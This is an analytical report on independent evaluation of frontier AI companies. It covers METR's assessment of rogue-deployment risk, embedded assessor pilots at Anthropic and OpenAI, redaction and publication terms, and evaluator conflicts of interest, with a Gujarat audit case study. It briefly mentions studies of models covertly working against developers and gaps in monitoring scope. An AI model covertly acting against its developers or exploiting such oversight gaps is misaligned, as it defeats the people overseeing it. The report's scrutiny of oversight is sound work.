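Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies agreed which confidential facts could appear, METR wrote a joint public report, which did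 not need their approval.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The pilot examined companies instead of single products, and so avoided some of the portfolio blindness that worries Brundage and colleagues. But METR seems to have relied on each company to say which of its models was most capable. The companies could also leave silently at any time before they approved the use of their information, so if one had disliked its private report and left, the public might never have known that it had taken part. All four stayed, but METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

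### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks.

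Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR this access. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That team is a useful benchmark because it writes Anthropic's risk reports and so presumably needs to see most of what bears on risk. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

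Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. The first assessment under the new terms suggests that this won't always be enough to reach a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

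The harshest criticism came before the arrangement began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. The comparison with banking does fail on the last point, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Six people also can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size, though they can look closely at a few important questions, as METR did in its first assessment.

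EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, so METR need not supply all the expertise.

### OpenAI's pilots and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei by pledging that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that later that month the company named four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

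The agreements followed on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the outsiders "embedded assessors". The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on two assessors' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

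| Assessor | Question | What it may see | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | In the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's work in training and tests, and of monitoring records | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities; a separate assessment of monitoring may follow |
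| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks on site from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

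These terms give outsiders much more access than a black-box test would. METR can search a major training run for failures that OpenAI missed. But the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to belittle its own project. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but sees them as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. That is plausible, because Anthropic describes the accord as requiring only a partnership with outside auditors or evaluators.

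Von Arx complained to NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer without that approval therefore can't explain a private worry to Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

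OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

It is reasonable to limit an assessor's access to what its question requires, and a four-month project hardly needs every file in the company. "Employee-level" access is also a vague standard, since companies restrict what their own employees can see. More importantly, an employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague about it, whereas an assessor may have to ask the company for permission to look further. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether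 to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The division of labour also leaves gaps. All four pilots deal mainly with the behaviour of models and the systems that watch them, so the public would not learn from them whether OpenAI protects its weights from thieves or stops criminals from misusing its products. OpenAI's summary of what assessors may see mentions source code, training data and technical documentation, but not compute records. Transluce expects to negotiate a broader assessment for early 2027, which will be a good test of whether OpenAI's terms improve with time.

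### Secrets and security

The companies have real secrets to protect, and Apollo's paper on training-run assessments distinguishes two kinds. Some information is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of lines of a model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. A company can protect this by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can transfer out. Other secrets, such as a new training method, can be explained in a sentence or two. Technical controls can't stop an assessor from remembering these, so companies rely mainly on confidentiality agreements.

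A company could show an outsider less by sharing only the training data between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or by letting assessors practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. It could also run the assessor's tests itself and hand back the results. But then the company would see the test questions, which Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to be able to keep private, and the assessor would have to trust the company to run the tests properly. Apollo prefers direct access to checkpoints because it lets the assessor change the questions in response to the answers.

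Overseers also have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. In February, METR (2026) reported that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating that model can see what it writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a company's name in a calendar entry or a bet on a prediction market. Restricting access this way limits the damage from a leak, but it probably also means that fewer colleagues can check a team's work.

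The precautions have not always been enough. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker got a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits that the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary tests also use models heavily, and it had no way to cap spending on the key.

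The incident in May came closer to exposing companies' secrets. While attackers were probing METR's systems, METR accidentally left open a route through its public website to a database of unpublished test data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some material from models with restricted access. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

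METR regards both incidents as near misses. Its security consultants confirmed its findings about the March theft, and METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and improved its monitoring. It deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account, but companies can fairly cite the episode when they insist that assessors work on site and on company hardware. METR's website could not have exposed the sensitive transcripts if they had never left the developers' machines. However, working this way makes assessors depend on the company's systems for every file, and may let the company see which files they open.

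## Who decides what the public gets to read?

Evaluators who see a company's secrets usually have to let the company check what they publish. On 5 November 2026, METR released two documents about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How a finding reaches the public

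A typical finding goes through five stages:

1. The company shows the overseer some evidence, and the overseer asks for more.
2. The overseer reaches its conclusions and sends the company a draft or a private report.
3. The company checks the text and asks the overseer to take out confidential material.
4. The two sides settle any disagreements, and the overseer publishes.
5. Journalists, analysts and officials condense the result for everyone else.

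In METR's spring exercise, the four companies could remove confidential facts but had no editorial control, so they could not rewrite conclusions. The public can still get a milder version of what the overseer found.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, included a section arguing that "automated R&D", meaning AI that does research and development by itself, had a very low risk of leading to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the section in May and agreed, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the report, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey, in which the company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed almost all of the criticism.

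A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start, leaving nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, none of which the public could examine in full. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Even an honest list of redactions wouldn't have shown readers that this evidence was missing.

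Delay also affects what the public can read. Anthropic's next risk report was public by 14 August, but METR's review of its section on automated R&D didn't come out until 5 November. For twelve weeks, the public had only the company's wording. Anthropic may not have caused the delay, because METR wrote the review as part of a longer investigation, which it published just a week after its staff finished their work at the company.

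### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

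METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

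METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

A reader who thinks the comparison with all developers is the fairest one could use the index to settle on 1.4 and regard METR's "around twice" as too high. But METR had seen much more than the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also provided figures on different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts of a future model's performance. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Because that evidence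 isn't public, a reader who prefers 1.4 can't tell whether it would change their mind.

Readers have less to go on about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to Mowshowitz. The absence of bottlenecks may matter more than the 1.9 figure to a government deciding whether to act, because it bears on how fast AI will improve in the next year, while the 1.9 figure describes the past one. The public mostly has to take METR's word for this finding.

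To show where the gaps were, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they arose in the text. It had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

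Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and it explains why so much of the best evidence was redacted, since the records that best show why one company's research is speeding up are likely to be the ones that would help a competitor speed up too. If so, heavy redaction will keep limiting investigations of this kind, even when the company is acting in good faith.

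Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was free to make. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Publishing it might have persuaded some sceptics and given others better arguments against METR's case.

### One speed-up, several versions

Anthropic had already addressed the speed-up in its August risk report, where it expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the public version, while METR read both. METR describes the difference in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second of the November documents, and Brinsa quotes the two versions side by side. When METR published, AP (2026) summed up METR's main finding in one sentence for a general audience.

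| Text | What it tells the reader | What the reader would reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The speed-up is less than twofold, perhaps much less |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but a factor above 2 is "plausible" | It is close to twofold and could be more |
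| METR's review of that report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators, in the private version, implies 1.97 | It is about twofold |
| METR's own assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | It is about twofold, give or take a lot |
| AP's summary | Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" | It is twofold |

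Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "less than two" was consistent with its private estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3, which the private version would have made look unlikely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and this seems right. That wording would have revealed no trade secret, so competition can't explain the choice.

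It also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers of the August report would have had little reason to suspect either conclusion.

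The versions are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic was estimating how much AI helps its researchers, while METR's headline figure covers the total pace of improvement, whatever the cause. Suppose that pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI would then have raised it to about 1.8, which is "not yet" a factor of 2. So METR's assessment doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was false, although many people who saw both headlines probably thought it did.

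AP made the opposite mistake from Anthropic, leaving out of its sentence both the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks, where a model's answers are easy to score. Readers lost these details without any redaction. An overseer can guard against this by putting its main caveat in the same sentence as its main number, though a news agency can still drop the caveat.

### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

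Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, the company can't veto METR's reports, which is an improvement on the earlier sabotage reviews, where it could have. But in the November assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and an investigation of a company's internal research consists largely of such information. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions was much narrower than this right, but another company with the same contract could remove a non-public fact because it was embarrassing.

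Transluce, which is about to begin its six-week pilot at OpenAI, has similar terms. It keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read the text before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. When OpenAI announced its four pilots, it said it could also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay may be justified if a report describes a security hole the company hasn't fixed, but a fixed limit would be valuable because a long delay could make a report on a fast-changing model worthless.

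Transluce's agreement also has a much stricter rule, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one of the handful of models Transluce will study is internal-only. If that model deceived its users and the released models did not, the public report could cover only the released models.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how much such a rule could keep from the public. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when a model called Mythos arrived, and had otherwise continued at the same rate. Data on internal models made that argument hard to defend and helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If METR had been working under Transluce's rule, it might have had to leave out the results that distinguished steady acceleration from a single jump.

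In other ways, Transluce's terms are better than a right to complain alone. Disagreements over redactions, like those over access, can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those about internal models, even if there is no disagreement. Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will describe its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard.

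An engineer who speaks candidly to an evaluator may still be mistaken, or may describe one team's habits as if the whole company shared them. A company can help by giving an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, which others can later hold it to. But if an overseer could publish only what the company was willing to attest, the report would leave out anything employees said that contradicted the official account. It is safer to publish both accounts and say which one the company attests to.

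### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The argument for redaction is stronger in AI than in most industries. If AI is speeding up AI research and this is dangerous, a detailed public account of how Anthropic does it could make the danger worse. People who worry most about the pace of AI therefore have some reason to want the details kept secret. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't infer the company's motive from its redactions.

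Cotra argues for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a personal essay written some weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra thinks the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for an expert's verdict to be enough. There are no settled methods, and companies' safety claims are often too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

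Cotra expects three benefits from this. AI companies would learn from one another's safety practices, which they seldom share in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster progress, could help set standards. And everybody could see which evaluators do good work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

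The first of these benefits is in tension with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because publication helps competitors learn. The world becomes safer if they copy a better way to monitor AI agents, but may become less safe if they copy a better way to train them. This suggests that redaction should depend on the subject, with a strong presumption in favor of publishing evidence about safeguards and more tolerance for secrecy about training methods. The two subjects would often overlap. METR's question, for example, was about research speed and could hardly be answered without evidence on training.

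The November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of Cotra's ideal. Cotra wrote that a careful reader could interpret METR's report on the Hugging Face hack about as well as Cotra could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can't do the same. They have to trust METR's honesty and also its judgment about ambiguous evidence, including whether fifteen interviews were enough and which of several interpretations was most likely.

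There is some reason to trust METR. It agreed with Anthropic about the risk but published criticism of the company's wording, and earlier in the year it had called the company's evidence inadequate. However, Anthropic had little reason to suppress the main finding, because its chief executive had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The terms will face a harder test when METR finds something that contradicts the company's public position or threatens its sales.

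### What a notice of redactions can achieve

METR's right to say that Anthropic had cut its evidence is an example of meta-transparency, an overseer's right to tell the public what it was not allowed to see or say. This right places little burden on a company, exposes no secrets, and lets readers adjust their confidence in a report. When METR published its report on four companies in the spring, it stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can fairly put more weight on that report's reasoning than on the November assessment's, though in both cases METR decided what counted as important.

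On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report and the basis for the redactions. The committee would hardly have known to ask for either without METR's disclosure.

Anthropic refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

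Anthropic's agreement has some value, since the company has seen all the evidence and might have preferred a less alarming result. But it is no substitute for an independent check. METR and Anthropic looked at the same data, and the public can't find out whether a third party would have interpreted it differently.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The accusation is a little unfair, because keeping research methods from competitors may serve safety too. The request is harder to turn down, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what other AI developers might learn, and a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, and METR's two near misses earlier in the year suggest that even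 a careful organisation can make security mistakes.

Giving the full report to a board, as Transluce will, avoids most of that risk. The members of OpenAI's safety committee can compare the published version with the original and object if a redaction has changed the meaning. But they belong to the organisation being examined, and the public will benefit only if they act on what they read or speak up. A regulator or a legislature would be more independent, though it would need people who could understand the evidence.

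An outside reader could check METR's assessment without repeating its investigation. There is a precedent in METR's own work: in October 2025 it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. A reader doing the same for METR's assessment could check that each cut matched the reason Anthropic gave and that METR described the missing evidence fairly. This might take days instead of months, and the redacted material would stay confidential. The public would still have to trust someone's judgment about how fast AI research is accelerating, but it would no longer have to rely on METR and Anthropic alone for assurance that the redacted material supports the conclusion.

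## Can an overseer be independent of a company it depends on?

An overseer can depend on a company in several ways, and a rule against one may do nothing about the others. METR took no payment for its autumn investigation of Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't have punished a harsh report by withholding a fee. But it could have refused METR access for future investigations.

### Kinds of dependence

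- Fees: a company that pays for an audit can hire someone else next year. It may also buy other services from the same firm.
- Future access: an evaluator that charges nothing still needs the company's permission to see unreleased models.
- Shares: someone who owns part of the company, or of its competitor, may gain or lose money when a report comes out.
- Job prospects: evaluators may hope to work for the company one day.
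- Friendships and shared outlook: people who trained together and worry about the same things may give each other the benefit of the doubt without noticing.
- Donors: a charity that refuses company money has to please whoever gives instead.

### When does it pay to soften a finding?

A simple model covers most of these cases. Let V be the value of the business or access that an auditor would lose by reporting frankly, q the chance that somebody catches the auditor softening a finding, and L the penalty if that happens. The auditor is tempted to soften the finding when

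V > q × L

Suppose that V is $2 million and L is $10 million. If q is 0.1, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the overseer does better by softening. If q is 0.3, the expected penalty is $3 million, and the overseer does better by being honest. The threshold is q = V/L, which here is 0.2. Reformers can also reduce V. If they cut it to $500,000, even a 10% chance of being caught is enough to make honesty the better choice.

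Many auditors would report honestly regardless of the incentives, out of conscience and professional pride. The model describes the pressure on them, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and a gentler reading is easy to justify. An auditor can also soften a report without writing anything false, by leaving out an awkward detail or choosing a milder adjective. Readers can rarely detect this, especially when the evidence is confidential, so q may be close to zero.

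Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is the standard example of a large V. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year. L was therefore about as large as it could be, but most of it fell on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked on Enron. The partners on the account had the most to gain from keeping the client happy. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if one team's leniency damaged the whole organisation's reputation.

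### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

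Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
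- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

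Random assignment and the flat fee cut V, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or pay extra for a good report. The re-checks raised q, and the accuracy bonus raised L.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

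The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. This also suggests that auditors can be impartial under the right incentives.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre whose affiliates ran the trial. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because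 the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price.

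### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditors can behave differently under different terms, so hiring a reputable evaluator doesn't guarantee independent oversight. Duflo and colleagues argue that under Gujarat's old system, a reputation for leniency helped auditors by attracting plants that wanted a good report. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is consistent with a conflict of interest.

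The re-checks are much harder to copy, because nobody can measure whether the risk of sabotage by a model is "very low but not negligible" in the way an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again ten days later. A second evaluator could still repeat a test on the same checkpoint, or recount how many times an internal monitor raised an alarm. AI overseers could therefore raise q for statements of fact, but would find that harder for the judgments that readers care about most.

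Gujarat's audit scheme also had legal backing and plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year. A plant that failed to file an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, around three in ten plants filed no audit in each year of the trial. An AI company risks much less if it ends its arrangement with an evaluator it dislikes.

Gujarat's audits were also unusually bad before the reforms, because auditors were inventing numbers. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators do that. Their bias is likely to be subtler, so similar reforms would probably bring smaller gains in AI.

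### Should evaluators charge?

Evaluators have adopted opposite policies on taking fees from AI companies. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it fell out with any one company.

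METR does accept free use of companies' models, which is a substantial gift, as the theft of $600,000 in donated credits showed. METR could now afford to pay for at least some of its use of public models. That would remove an unnecessary tie to the companies, though access to unreleased models isn't for sale.

Donors can also exert pressure. Some of METR's funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding little to worry about. That would give METR a reason to overstate risks, despite the pressure to be tactful with companies whose access it needs. The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different parts of a report. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and still be lenient towards the company that gave it access.

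Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. This is a fair point, since a donor who pays for a free evaluation of OpenAI is covering a cost that OpenAI could easily afford.

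Apollo's ban on payment by results prevents the most direct form of bribery, in which a company pays more for a favorable finding. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to a similar reform, under which they would charge upfront. But an auditor paid a fixed fee still hopes for another contract, and that can influence its findings even if the company never mentions it.

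### METR's admission

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still worry about access. In 2025, OpenAI was about to release its model gpt-oss-120b openly, and it asked METR to review its experiments on whether criminals could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but under its nondisclosure agreement it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the work.

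No company could veto METR's Frontier Risk Report the following spring, but in it METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both its process and its judgment calls. It gave these examples:

- It let companies leave the exercise silently.
- It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without METR noting this in the text.
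- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices are easy to defend. Careful writers drop claims that are both poorly supported and irrelevant. But evaluators should apply that rule equally to flattering claims, and METR mentions applying it only to unflattering ones. Avoiding comparisons seems the most harmful choice. A customer or regulator would want to know whether one company monitors its AI agents much worse than the rest, and the prospect of ranking last might have pushed the companies to improve.

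METR deserves credit for this unusual admission. No reader could have discovered from the published report that METR had let a redaction pass or dropped a sentence, so q is almost zero for this kind of softening. The admission is also good evidence that access can influence an evaluator that takes no fees. It doesn't show that METR changed any important conclusion, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that there are limits to how much it will soften what it says.

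One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was probably true in the spring, when companies took part voluntarily. It may be less true now that six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but they can still choose which ones. METR already knew about this problem in 2024, when *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* said that how much auditing METR did would depend partly on whether companies were willing to grant access and whether governments would require it.

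The timing of an agreement can make the pressure worse. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. The two organisations haven't settled the details of the broader assessment they intend to begin in early 2027, so Transluce may be negotiating for better access while it finishes its report on OpenAI. It could lose the larger project if the report is harsh, and its staff could sincerely believe that the project would do more good than a few blunt sentences. People who care about their work may find this reason to soften a report harder to resist than money.

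Contracts can protect a single report. Under Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That clause would help Apollo publish bad news, but it couldn't oblige OpenAI to invite Apollo back.

### Staff, shares and future jobs

Even if an evaluator has no financial tie to a company, its employees may have one. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce employee and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will work with its unreleased models, but vetting also lets it decide whether its overseers are independent enough, and it could use the same power to keep out a critic. It would help if Transluce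 published any rejections of its staff, as it will publish any refusals of its requests for access.

OpenAI has also included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessors. A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and working for its overseer, in either order. Someone who has just left OpenAI may be judging their own work or their friends', while an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason to impress it. If a company hires a member of its auditor's team into a senior financial role, American law makes the audit firm wait a year before auditing the company again. AI changes quickly, so an expert who sat out a year might return with outdated knowledge.

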